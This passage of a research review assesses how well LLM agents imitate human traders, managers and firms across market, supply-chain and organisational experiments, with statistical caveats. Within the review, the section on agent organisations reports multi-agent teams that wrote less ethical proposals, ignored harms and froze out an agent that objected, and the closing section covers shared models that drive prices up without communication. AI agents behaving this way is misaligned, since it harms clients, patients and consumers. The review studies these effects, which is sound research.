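Grok-2 produced a boom and a crash, and its prices had a correlation of 0.56 with the average human path. But correlation doesn't measure how far prices rose above the true value. Human prices averaged 17.3 above it, about four times the gap for Grok-2. Henning and colleagues also classified Mistral Large as human-like because its prices rose and then crashed, even though their correlation with the human path was slightly negative (−0.11).

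People and agents traded under slightly different conditions. People had 20 seconds to enter their orders and chose between lotteries after each round, while the agents had no time limit and could write plans for later rounds. Some of the human overpricing may have come from haste. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and not all newer models behave this way.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models, from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3 Flash, in a related experiment in which participants forecast prices but do not trade. Six participants forecast the price of a share over 50 periods and earn more when they are accurate. Their forecasts also determine the price:

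price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

Here 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate, so the share is worth 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so a shared forecast of a high price produces a price almost as high. The participants know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula, and the software rejects forecasts above 1,000.

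In the original experiment, published in 2008, five of six human groups produced a bubble, which Saxena and colleagues define as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Five of the 15 models also produced bubbles. With three others (GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash), the price stayed at or very near 60, and the remaining seven showed neither pattern.

Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, matched people most closely. It formed a bubble in all 20 runs, and its average price was 325% above the true value, compared with 240% for people. But its bubbles grew faster and deflated more slowly than human ones. They took 6.6 periods to build and 8.6 to lose half their height, compared with 15.6 and 3.2 for human bubbles. A regulator who used these agents to estimate how long a bubble takes to build would get less than half the human figure.

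Memorisation probably does not explain the match, because Qwen3-14B could not identify the experiment from its instructions, while o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could. Selection is a bigger worry, because Qwen3-14B was the best of 15 candidates judged against only six human groups, and one of that many models may come close by chance. The larger Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in only 40% of runs. Researchers would need to test Qwen3-14B in a different market, without picking a new best model, before relying on it as a human proxy.

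### Variety between traders

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) shows this effect in a market for credence goods, which are goods and services, such as car repairs, where sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need.

Each of four buyers has a problem that is equally likely to be small or big, and only the four sellers know which. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market receives 1.6. Sellers post a price for each type of repair. They can cheat by doing the cheap repair on a big problem, doing the expensive repair on a small one, or charging for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one.

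Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each version of the game, using GPT-5.1, a model from 2025. They compared the results with a human experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011. In the basic version, where buyers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next, agent buyers traded about as often as human buyers, but they mostly chose the same seller as one another, while the humans spread themselves over several. In an average round, 77% of agent buyers traded, compared with 73% of human buyers. Sellers with at least one customer had an average of 3.03 of the four buyers in the agent markets and 1.54 in the human ones.

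Forecasters show a similar pattern. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and April 2024 in a market with almost the same price formula as the one above. They summarised each participant's forecasts with an equation:

forecast = α₁ × last price + α₂ × own last forecast + (1 − α₁ − α₂) × 60 + β × last change in price

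A participant with a β of 1 expects the last rise or fall in price to repeat in full, and one with a β of 0 ignores it. The human average was 0.67. GPT-4 was close to this, and GPT-3.5 was higher. But the human participants differed from one another much more than the LLM agents did in all three weights. Some humans just added the trend to the last price, and neither model produced a group like that.

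Henning and colleagues also report that their agents used less varied strategies than people did. They measure this by the variation in traders' final wealth, but their table gives that figure only for the models, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Variety among traders matters because a market of identical traders can behave differently from a mixed market with the same average. If everyone follows the trend equally, nobody sells early, but a few sceptics may end a boom sooner by doing so.

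### When the rules change

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also compared two kinds of market. In the one described above, higher forecasts push the price up, as they do for shares. In the other, higher forecasts push it down, as when farmers who expect a good price plant more and flood the market. If the average forecast is 70, the price is about 69.5 in the first market and 50.5 in the second.

People follow trends in the first kind of market and ignore them in the second, where prices settle within about ten periods. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also followed trends in the first market and largely ignored them in the second, where prices took 10 to 15 periods to settle with GPT-4 and about 25 with GPT-3.5. Of all these experiments, this one gives the best support for using LLMs as proxies for people, although both models are now more than two years old.

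GPT-5.1 did much worse in the credence-goods market under a new rule, called verifiability, that requires sellers to charge for the repair they actually do. In theory, the rule should make sellers honest. A seller who charges 3 for the cheap repair and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat, so buyers should look for sellers who make the same profit on both repairs.

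With people, the rule reduced the share of big problems that received the useless cheap repair from 73% to 53%. With GPT-5.1 and no instructions about its goals, the share was 99.8% without the rule and 100% with it. The average price paid fell from 4.66 to 2.70 among agents, but only from 5.35 to 5.19 among people. The agent buyers looked for low prices instead of equal margins, so sellers could keep cheating as long as their prices were low.

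Erlei and Meub emphasise a different comparison, the change in efficiency, which is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved. They report that with the rule, efficiency rose from 0.13 to 0.34 among people but fell from 0.47 to 0.09 among agents. The fall among agents probably had little to do with the rule. Agent sellers almost always did the cheap repair in both versions, and a cheap repair fixes only small problems, so about half of the repairs should have worked in each. The reported profits imply that 63% worked without the rule and 40% with it. The markets without the rule must therefore have had a larger share of small problems. If half of the problems had been small in both versions, efficiency among agents would have been about 0.25 without the rule and 0.31 with it.

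There is strong evidence that the rule failed to make the agents honest, but only weak evidence that it damaged their market. The efficiency levels for people and agents are also not directly comparable, because the human sellers had an outside option worth 1.6 and the agent sellers had none.

### Attempts to close the gap

Defenders of using LLM agents as stand-ins for people can argue that a poor match comes from an old model or a crude set-up, and that better models, more memory, assigned personalities or training on human data would fix it. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, with mixed results.

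Newer models do not reliably behave more like people. Saxena and colleagues found that bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability that also extrapolated trends aggressively. Weaker models did not extrapolate steeply enough to start a bubble, and the strongest ones tended to work out that the share was worth 60 and forecast that price. In the double auction, the small GPT-5.4-mini was also more like the students than GPT-5.4 was. Neither study isolated the effect of ability, but both suggest that upgrading the model can make it a worse stand-in for people. Reasoning had the opposite effect in Qwen3-14B, which formed bubbles in all 20 runs when it reasoned before answering and in none of 40 runs with reasoning switched off. Researchers who have validated one model therefore need to repeat the comparison with human traders after changing the version or even a setting.

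In the 2024 forecasting experiment, GPT-4's prices never settled when each agent could reread only one of its own earlier answers, but they did when it could reread three or more. The agents saw the full price history in every case. Saxena and colleagues varied memory and temperature for Qwen3-14B and got a bubble in 56 of 58 runs. Average overpricing ranged from 321% to 413% across the settings, well above the 240% for human traders.

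Personas, which are prompts that give each agent a character or role, can create variety. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a stock market in which copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played roles such as value investor, speculator and market maker (a trader who constantly offers to both buy and sell). The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money. In one test, eight agents traded a share worth 28 for 15 rounds. The price rose towards 28 when it started at 14, but stayed far above 28 when it started at 56.

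That asymmetry looks like human exuberance, but there was no human comparison group, and the prompts may have produced it. Two of the eight agents were instructed to believe that prices should be higher, and none were instructed to believe that they should be lower. If the agents differ because of roles the researcher wrote, the results partly repeat the researcher's assumptions, which is an old objection to rule-based simulations.

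Personas can also move agents past the human result. When Erlei and Meub told LLM sellers to care only about fairness, the share of big problems that got the cheap repair fell from 99.8% to 1.7%, compared with 73% among human sellers. A mixture of selfish and fair sellers might come closer to the human result, as Horton and colleagues' mixture did in dictator games, but Erlei and Meub gave all the sellers in a market the same goal.

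Mixing models is another way to get variety. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. About half of the runs produced a bubble, although only two of the six models formed bubbles on their own. The mixed market is less uniform than most single-model markets, but nobody has shown that the mixture resembles a human group. Mixing can also change how a model behaves. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 among its own copies, but when it was the only Gemini agent among five Qwen3-14B agents, it began following the trend and earned more than they did. A model's behaviour among its own copies is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a mixed market, including one that contains people.

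None of the six studies trained a model on records of human trading. Gui and Toubia's success with survey answers suggests that such training could help, and Henning and colleagues' human markets alone contain about 10,000 rounds of individual trading decisions. To test this convincingly, researchers would train a model on some of these markets and then have it predict a human market with a different rule, such as a higher interest rate or a longer horizon. They would have to check the timing of the crash and the differences between traders as well as the average price, since a model could learn to reproduce a price of 31 without learning why people pay it.

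## Comparing the agents with managers and organisations

An agent that trades like a laboratory participant may still not behave like the people who run companies. Researchers who simulate firms usually want to know how purchasing managers, heads of pricing or chief executives make decisions, but data on those decisions are scarce, so most tests compare the agents with laboratory participants who play managers.

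### Students, online respondents and executives

University students are easy to recruit, but most are young and have never run an organisation. Online respondents vary more in age and background, but few have set a company's prices. Executives are a small group whom employers have selected over many years, partly for how they make decisions, and they have had years of feedback from a particular industry. They also rarely have time for experiments, which makes simulating them attractive.

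When a researcher compares agents with students and then draws conclusions about managers, the errors can add up. Suppose the agents' average order differs from the students' by 10 units, and the students' average differs from the managers' by 15. The agents' average then differs from the managers' by 25 units if both differences are in the same direction, and by 5 if they are in opposite directions.

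Experience does not always change behaviour, though. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, cite research in which professionals made the same stock-ordering mistakes as laboratory participants. For that task, students may be an adequate substitute for professionals. Assuming the same about closing a factory would be risky, because experience, relationships and the law all affect that decision.

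A manager also knows and cares about things that a prompt rarely includes. She may have heard that a rival's main supplier is in trouble. Her career is at stake, so she may turn down a gamble that would benefit the firm on average but get her fired if it failed. She has to win over colleagues, and may later have to explain her decisions to a board or a court. An experimenter can describe all of this in a prompt, but the agent still faces no real consequences for what it decides.

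These gaps are a problem when an agent stands in for a human. They matter less in studies of decisions that firms delegate to agents, because a pricing agent in actual use has no career either, and the firm can give it private information.

### Ordering stock and running a supply chain

Human biases are best measured in operations management, the study of how firms buy, make and deliver goods. In the field's newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing demand, and unsold units are worthless. Suppose a unit costs 3 and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300. The seller should add units until the chance of selling the next one falls to 3/12, or 25%, which happens at an order of 225. If the unit costs 9 instead, the best order is 75.

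People order too little of the profitable product and too much of the unprofitable one. One explanation is that they start from average demand, here 150, and don't move far enough from it. They also chase demand, ordering more after a busy day even when one day's demand doesn't help predict the next day's.

Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-4o and a small Llama model repeated newsvendor tasks and compared the results with published human benchmarks. All three models showed the same pattern of ordering too little and too much, and overall they chased demand more than people do. GPT-4 missed the best order by up to 70% more than people did, while GPT-4o came close to the best order. Lost profit grows with the square of the error. In the example above, ordering 45 units too few costs about 41 out of an expected profit of 1,013, and an error 70% larger costs about 117.

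A company that wants software to order its stock should prefer GPT-4o. Neither GPT model is well suited to predicting human buyers, since GPT-4 exaggerates the human error and GPT-4o largely lacks it. Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' architecture, because the errors persisted when the prompt supplied the formula for the best order. But the models differ in their training too, and OpenAI has not published the architecture of either GPT model, so the experiment cannot identify the cause. All three models are at least two years old.

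A manager's incentives could also push her orders away from the laboratory pattern. Suppose a buyer's boss blames her for empty shelves, and she treats each missed sale as costing her another 9 on top of the lost margin of 9. Her own best order is then about 257 instead of 225. A simulation that reproduced the laboratory bias would predict an order below 225, so it would get the direction of her error wrong.

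Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran a broader test. They used human data from a project in which several research groups had repeated ten influential experiments from the journal *Management Science*. They dropped one that measured reaction speed. In the other nine, participants acted as managers in tasks on stock ordering, supply chains, auctions, queues and forecasting. Zhang and colleagues adapted the human instructions into prompts for GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, and collected as many simulated answers as there were human ones. In one prompt, the model plays the owner of a business that sells widgets for 25 days, and three dice decide each day's demand.

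The models often reproduced an experiment's main effect. In the widget business, for example, people order more when they finance the stock themselves than when their customers do, and the models did too. But the spread of the models' answers often differed from the spread of people's answers. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the answers in one set would have to move to match the other set. If half the people order 100 and half order 200, while every agent orders 150, the averages are the same but the Wasserstein distance is 50.

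Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this distance in some experiments and increased it in others. Adjusting the temperature and similar settings reduced it more consistently. But researchers need human answers to know which settings work, so they cannot tune a model this way for a decision that nobody has studied, unless the settings carry over between tasks. Some of the nine experiments were also published more than 20 years ago, so memorisation may explain part of the agreement on the main effects.

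The spread matters most in a supply chain, where one firm's odd order becomes the next firm's demand. In the beer game, four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and try to meet demand at the lowest total cost. Deliveries take time, and many players forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received. The usual result is the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely at each step away from the customer.

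Even sensible ordering rules can amplify a small change in demand along a supply chain. Suppose each firm keeps one week's sales in stock, and customers buy 11 cases one week instead of the usual 10. The retailer orders 12: 11 to replace what it sold and 1 to raise its stock. The wholesaler's sales have risen by 2, so it orders 14. By the same rule, the distributor orders 18 and the factory brews 26.

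Human players make this worse by panicking and hoarding, as *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes. The paper treats the bullwhip as a result of players reasoning to different depths, and simulates them with shallow-thinking and deep-thinking agents. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) identifies variation between runs as another cause, specific to LLM agents, whose decisions can differ even when demand and stock levels are identical. In the example above, a retailer that orders 12 cases by chance sets off the same escalation as one responding to a real rise in demand.

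A simulated supply chain could therefore have as large a bullwhip effect as one run by people, but for a different reason, so a remedy that works for one might fail for the other. One of the nine experiments tests whether orders become steadier when players can see stock levels along the whole chain. Seeing them gives people less reason to panic, but it may do little about orders that vary because the model generates text at random. Running the game with constant demand would show how much of the bullwhip effect comes from the agents themselves.

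Some researchers have no human data and compare the agents with a mathematical optimum. Chen, Karaduman and Kuang (2025), in *Behavioral Generative Agents for Energy Operations*, had agents manage a household battery for 20 simulated days, charging it when electricity was cheap and selling when it was expensive. The agents did worse as the price patterns became harder, which Chen and colleagues describe as a human-like limitation. But almost any imperfect decision-maker does worse on harder problems. Showing that the agents resemble households would require evidence that households make the same mistakes.

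### Searching for a strategy

Strategy researchers often treat a company's plan as a combination of choices that affect one another, such as price, product range and sales channel. The alien game is a laboratory version of the search for a good combination. The player sells pictures to an alien whose taste is unknown. Each picture has ten symbols that can be on or off, which allows 1,024 pictures. The player has 24 trials to earn as much as possible, and in each one can test a new picture or sell the best one found so far.

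The game has three levels of complexity. At the lowest level, each symbol adds to the price independently, so a player can find the best picture by switching the symbols one at a time and keeping every improvement. At the highest level, the value of each symbol depends on the other nine, so switching one can change the value of all ten. A player who finds a good picture therefore learns very little about the pictures that differ from it by one symbol.

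Albert and Billinger (2024), in *Reproducing and Extending Experiments in Behavioral Strategy with Large Language Models*, ran 69 GPT-4o agents at each level and compared them with 69 people from an earlier experiment. The two groups stopped searching at a similar pace, and about 20% of each were still trying new pictures in the last trial. But the agents searched closer to what they already knew, with new pictures that differed from their best one by an average of 1.31 symbols, compared with 2.36 for people. In their first attempt, people typically changed about four symbols and agents about two. The agents also varied less.

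A strategy researcher could use the agents' timing to predict reasonably well when people stop looking for a better plan, but the agents' choices would lead the researcher to underestimate how bold people's alternatives are.

Albert and Billinger then added 14 agents that ran on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model. The average distance rose to 2.20 and its standard deviation to 1.93, close to the human figure of 1.97. They suggest that mixing models can make up for the missing variety. But to raise the average that much, the new agents must have changed six or seven symbols at a time if they searched in as many trials as the others, and somewhat fewer if they searched for longer. Setting all ten symbols at random would change five on average. The mixture may therefore consist of many cautious agents and a few erratic ones. Such a group can have the same average and standard deviation as a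 group of people even if none of its agents searches like a typical person. Albert and Billinger also compared the mixture with the same human data that had revealed the missing variety, so a new task would be a fairer test.

In another version of the game, Albert and Billinger asked 900 agents to think aloud and measured how much of the text was about the future rather than the past. Agents that wrote more about the future were more likely to stop searching. Albert and Billinger sensibly propose testing this on people. But part of the link may be built into the measure, because an agent that has decided to sell its best picture for the remaining trials is likely to write about those trials.

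The game's inventors built it around an alien and meaningless symbols so that players could not rely on earlier experience. This makes the comparison with LLM agents easier to interpret, but it also removes much of the advantage an experienced strategist would have over a student.

### Virtual chief executives

Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, tried to simulate particular executives from public records. They started with 25 chief executives of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, and gathered video interviews, news articles and annual-report addresses from 2000 to 2025. Software scored each executive's language from 0 to 10 on five moral concerns (harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity). The researchers then used an OpenAI model to build four versions of each executive, one each from demographic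 and career details alone, the texts alone, the details with the moral scores, and the texts with the scores.

Every version answered a standard questionnaire about the five concerns. The version with the details and scores came closest to the software's scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.67 for four of the concerns and 0.18 for authority. But its prompt already contained those scores, so the result mainly shows that the model can follow a description, not that the description fits the executive. When the model had only the texts, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.35. Its answers therefore differed from the software's scores even though both were based on the same texts, and without answers from the executives there is no way to tell which were more accurate.

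Next, Garzon-Vico and colleagues built 181 virtual executives from details and five moral scores, and compared them with 307 people from a 2015 psychology study. The 307 were a general sample, not executives. The task was six dilemmas about whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save several, and none involved a business decision. The researchers ran the virtual executives under two instructions, one to rely on a single moral score at a time and one to use all five together. The table gives the correlation between each moral concern and willingness to accept the sacrifice.

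| Moral concern | 307 people | Virtual executives, one score at a time | Virtual executives, all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | −0.21 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Fairness | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| Loyalty | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Authority | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Purity | −0.16 | −0.07 | 0.01 |

People who cared more about harm or purity were less willing to accept the sacrifice. The virtual executives showed almost no such link. Garzon-Vico and colleagues stress that most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. But three of the five human correlations were close to zero, so a model that answered at random would also have matched those three.

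They also suggest that the weaker reactions to harm may be realistic, because executives tend to reason in a calculating way, and they call this a "CEO flavor". That is possible, but then both a match and a mismatch with the general public would count as evidence for the simulation, and only answers from real executives could prove it wrong. They present the method as a complement to research on real people, and acknowledge that the model's training data almost certainly included some of the executives' public material.

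A more useful test would involve business decisions. Researchers could build each virtual executive from material up to a certain date, ask it whether the company would cut its research budget the following year, and compare the answer with what happened. They should also ask a virtual version of a different executive the same question. If that version predicts just as well, the first executive's personal record has not improved the prediction.

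### Real managers and their prices

Han, Huffman and Liu (2024) studied how real managers set prices. As Fish and colleagues summarise the findings, managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high when they answered open-ended survey questions, while those with lower skills favoured undercutting competitors and overestimated how profitable it would be. In their actual pricing, the lower-skilled managers persistently charged less, got into more price wars and earned lower profits.

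Fish and colleagues liken the lower-skilled managers to their agents with the undercutting prompt, which also charged less and earned less. But the managers differed in skill, whereas the agents were copies of one model with different instructions. The model's ability would be a closer equivalent of skill, and when Keppo and colleagues replaced one of two agents with a smaller model, the average price barely changed.

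The two studies also support different conclusions about causes. Han, Huffman and Liu could not establish that a preference for undercutting leads managers to set low prices, because cognitive skill might affect their pricing directly. Fish and colleagues could replace an agent's notes and observe that its next price changed. Their experiment shows what affects GPT-4's prices, but it leaves open whether a preference for undercutting causes managers to set low ones.

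The human data show that pricing managers disagree about undercutting and that the disagreement affects profits. One agent with the instruction "you are a pricing manager" cannot represent both views. To simulate these managers, a researcher would have to give the agents the same cost and sales figures the managers had, and reproduce the share who undercut as well as the average price.

### From a manager to a firm

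Even an agent that perfectly copied a pricing manager would not reproduce the behaviour of her firm. A firm's price may start from a routine, such as adding 40% to the cost, change after sales and finance argue over it, and then need approval from someone who doesn't deal with customers. Some firms are content with a satisfactory profit, or simply imitate a successful rival. Zou and colleagues cite a long tradition of organisation theory, including Cyert and March, which holds that an organisation's actions cannot be reduced to those of its members. A prompt such as "you are the firm" replaces all this with one decision-maker and one goal. CEO-Bench similarly puts a single agent in charge of an entire company.

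Bargaining within a firm can leave it without a consistent goal to put in the prompt. Suppose three departments have to respond to a rival's price cut. Sales would prefer to match it, then to advertise more, then to do nothing. Finance would prefer to do nothing, then to match, then to advertise. Marketing would prefer to advertise, then to do nothing, then to match. Two of the three departments prefer matching to advertising, two prefer advertising to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to matching. Whichever option the firm chooses, a majority would prefer another, so the outcome depends on who sets the agenda or makes the final decision. Companies seldom decide such things by a vote, but their choices still depend on internal power.

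Decisions also take longer in a hierarchy, and the delay can change the result of a pricing experiment. In the two-firm market described earlier, where the rival responds in the next round, undercutting the monopoly price is profitable only for a firm that values each round's profit at less than about 39% of the previous round's. If the rival takes three rounds to respond, the threshold rises to about 73%. Agents that respond immediately can therefore make high prices look easier to maintain than they would be between firms that decide slowly. When a firm leaves its prices to software, one agent per firm is a fair description.

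Zou and colleagues' benchmark does test resemblance to real organisations. Its results suggest that a general description of an organisation helps very little. Adding a human-written profile raised the average score on the Wikipedia decisions by only 0.5 points, compared with 7.2 points for decision rules drawn from the organisation's past behaviour. Organisations also change, and in a separate test on later periods, rules that they kept updating with new decisions scored 72.1, compared with 68.6 for rules they left unchanged.

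But the benchmark treats each organisation as a single unit, and its makers removed actions that they attributed to individuals. It can show whether a model predicts what an organisation did, but not whether the model reaches that decision in the same way. The sources also favour famous organisations and decisions that became public, so a plan that the finance department rejected in a meeting would rarely appear on Wikipedia.

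### Agents in roles

Another approach is to build the organisation out of several agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, simulated a consultancy and a software team. In the consultancy, agents with roles such as research director, cost specialist and web-search intern exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. The ten briefs came from cases in which American regulators had taken action against companies, for example over discriminatory lending. In the software team, a project manager divided the work among coding agents, who approved one another's code. The team's two tasks were to build a news recommender that could attract more views by recommending misinformation, and a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

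Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, compared each organisation with a single agent that used the same model. They scored business results and ethics separately, each from 0 to 1. For the consultancy, the ethics score measured how well the proposal followed the published principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For the software, it depended on the share of misinformation or of missed sepsis cases. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's.

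| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The consultancy experiment directly tests the "you are the firm" prompt, because Shen and colleagues told the single agent to imagine a discussion among the consultancy's staff before it wrote the proposal. With Opus 4.1, an imagined discussion and a real exchange of emails led to very different proposals. With Opus 4.5, the difference almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but remained in the news recommender. The GPT models mostly showed no ethics gap. Whether one agent can replace a group therefore depends on the model and the task, and a researcher who uses one agent per firm should check that the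 replacement works for the model and task in their study.

Part of the gap arose because single agents more often refused to write a proposal, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded the refusals, 78% of the ethics gap in the consultancy remained. The transcripts suggest two explanations. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, worked on their part without considering who might be harmed. And when an agent did raise an objection, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

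Many employees will recognise being left out of meetings, and Shen and colleagues compare their agents with human organisations. But they did not give the same briefs to human consultants. People only rated 74 of the proposals, and they also found those from the agent organisations less ethical. Their ratings support the scoring but are not evidence that human consultancies would produce similar proposals. The experiment is useful to a firm considering delegating work to a team of agents, because it measures performance and adherence to a set of principles.

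The reporting structure also had little effect on the gap. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat groups and random networks. In these organisations, a hierarchy mainly determines who can email whom. No agent can promote or dismiss another, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a hierarchy affects people who want to keep their jobs.

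In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) simulated a year at a software company. Fifteen agents worked as boss, managers and workers in three departments, and a system called TaskWeave broke the yearly plan down into quarterly, monthly and weekly tasks. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the company reached 82% of its monthly checkpoints on time and 93% eventually. With a weaker model, GLM-4-Flash, it reached 58% of its weekly checkpoints on time. A Llama model could not produce plans structured enough to score.

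These figures measure whether the agents can maintain a coherent plan. A language model wrote the checkpoints, and the completion rates came from summaries of the agents' work. Zhu and colleagues also compared the division of work among the roles with what experts considered appropriate, but not with the records of a real company. They leave better measures of behavioural and economic validity to future research. A higher score might even mean that the simulation is less realistic. With Gemini, the company eventually completed 99% of its weekly checkpoints, whereas real companies abandon projects and their managers quietly ignore plans they dislike.

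Researchers could test how closely agent teams resemble human teams by giving both the same roles and brief, then comparing what they decide and how they reach the decision. For example, they could give a junior member of each team the same objection to raise and count how often it changes the final proposal.

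## Counting the data and correcting it with human answers

All runs of one model share the same training, so a thousand runs do not count as a thousand separate firms. Before analysing the results, the researcher has to decide what counts as one observation, based on the claim being tested.

### How many observations a simulation contains

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each prompt, and in each run two firms set prices for 300 rounds. This produced 12,600 prices per prompt but only 21 independent observations, because prices within a run depend on earlier ones. Treating every price as an independent observation would be pseudoreplication, which *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) lists among the common failures of research with LLMs.

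Whether separate runs count as independent depends on what they represent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from fresh conversations can be independent draws from one model's range of answers, but that treating them as different participants inflates the sample size. Suppose a researcher runs five models 200 times each to estimate what LLM pricing agents charge in general. A standard formula gives the effective sample size, the number of fully independent observations that would make the average equally precise:

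effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs and m is the number per model. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in prices that comes from differences between models rather than between runs of the same model. If ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.3 = 60.7, and the thousand runs give about as much information as 16 independent observations.

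| Models | Runs per model | Total runs | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 13.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 16.5 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 63.7 |

Running the same five models ten times as often barely increases the effective sample size, while spreading the original thousand runs over 20 models nearly quadruples it.

Five models can provide as much information as 16 independent observations because, in this formula, an independent observation is a single run of a newly chosen model, which varies by chance as well as by model. Averaging 200 runs of each model removes most of the chance variation, so each average provides as much information as about three such runs. But the researcher still has only five models from which to judge how much models differ, so a 95% confidence interval calculated from the five averages extends 2.78 standard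 errors on either side, instead of the usual 1.96.

The value of 0.3 is realistic. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found an intraclass correlation of 0.361 in a memory experiment with six LLMs, though it notes that six models give only an imprecise estimate. The correlation could easily be higher for prices, since different models have settled at very different prices in the same market.

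The formula fits questions about the average level across models, such as how much LLM agents charge. A firm that wants to know how one model will behave with one prompt needs only to run that combination repeatedly. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) accepts generalising results to the same model with the same settings and similarly chosen prompts. One model can also be enough to show that a mechanism is possible.

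Comparisons need a different calculation. If every model plays the market both with and without a new rule, each model's usual price level cancels out, and the calculation depends on how much the rule's effect differs between models. A similar effect in all five models can be convincing even if their prices are far apart. But if prices rise in two models and fall in three, the researcher can't use extra runs of those models to predict what a sixth would do.

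Prompts can also be a sample. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies to LLMs an argument that the psychologist Herbert Clark made in 1973 about experiments with words. Two experimenters who compare nouns with verbs, each using different words and many participants, can reach opposite, statistically significant conclusions. Each has good evidence about the chosen words but very little about nouns and verbs in general. Small changes in a prompt's wording can likewise change prices, so an experiment with two prompts has a sample of only two for any claim about the instructions that firms write.

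Even the number of models can be misleading, because developers train some models on the output of others. Keppo and colleagues mainly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models to imitate its own R1 model. A study that used it alongside a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model would have fewer than three independent sources of evidence.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each model and analyse the averages. Lin also recommends multilevel models, which estimate variation between models and between runs together, and warns that the usual corrections for clustered data are unreliable with few clusters. The paper should report the number of models and the intraclass correlation so that readers can do the calculation themselves.

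Because each run costs little, it is also easy to test too many things. If each of the 48 combinations of instruction, model and memory suggested earlier were a separate test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 91%. Lin advises naming one or a few main comparisons in advance, applying a stricter threshold if there are several, and disclosing everything else, including prompts that the researcher tried and dropped.

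### Rivals that use the same model

Shared training matters inside a market too, when competing firms buy the same system. Cao and Hu (2026), in *Collusive Pricing Under LLM*, a theoretical paper since retitled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, show how this could raise prices without any communication between the firms. Two sellers each ask the same LLM whether to charge a high or a low price. The model leans towards high prices with probability θ and towards low prices otherwise. Each seller's answer matches that leaning with probability f, so the chance that both charge the high price is

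θf² + (1 − θ)(1 − f)²

If θ is 0.5 and f is 0.9, both sellers charge the high price in 41% of rounds and the low price in another 41%. They charge different prices in the remaining 18%, whereas two sellers who each tossed a coin would differ in half of all rounds.

This correlation can mislead a developer who retrains the model on the sellers' results. Suppose each seller earns 3 when both prices are high and 2 when both are low. When the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller earns more with the low price whatever the rival does. But a seller who receives a high recommendation usually has a rival who received one too, so sellers given high recommendations average 2.73 and those given low ones average 2.27. Retraining on these results pushes the model towards high prices. With f at 0.7, the averages are 2.37 and 2.63, and retraining pushes the model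 towards low prices.

For these payoffs, the switch happens when f is about 0.79. Above that, the outcome depends on how often the model initially leans towards high prices. With f at 0.9 and plenty of data for each retraining, a model that starts above about 8% ends up at about 92%. Cao and Hu point out that firms make a high f more likely when they set the temperature near zero to get reproducible prices.

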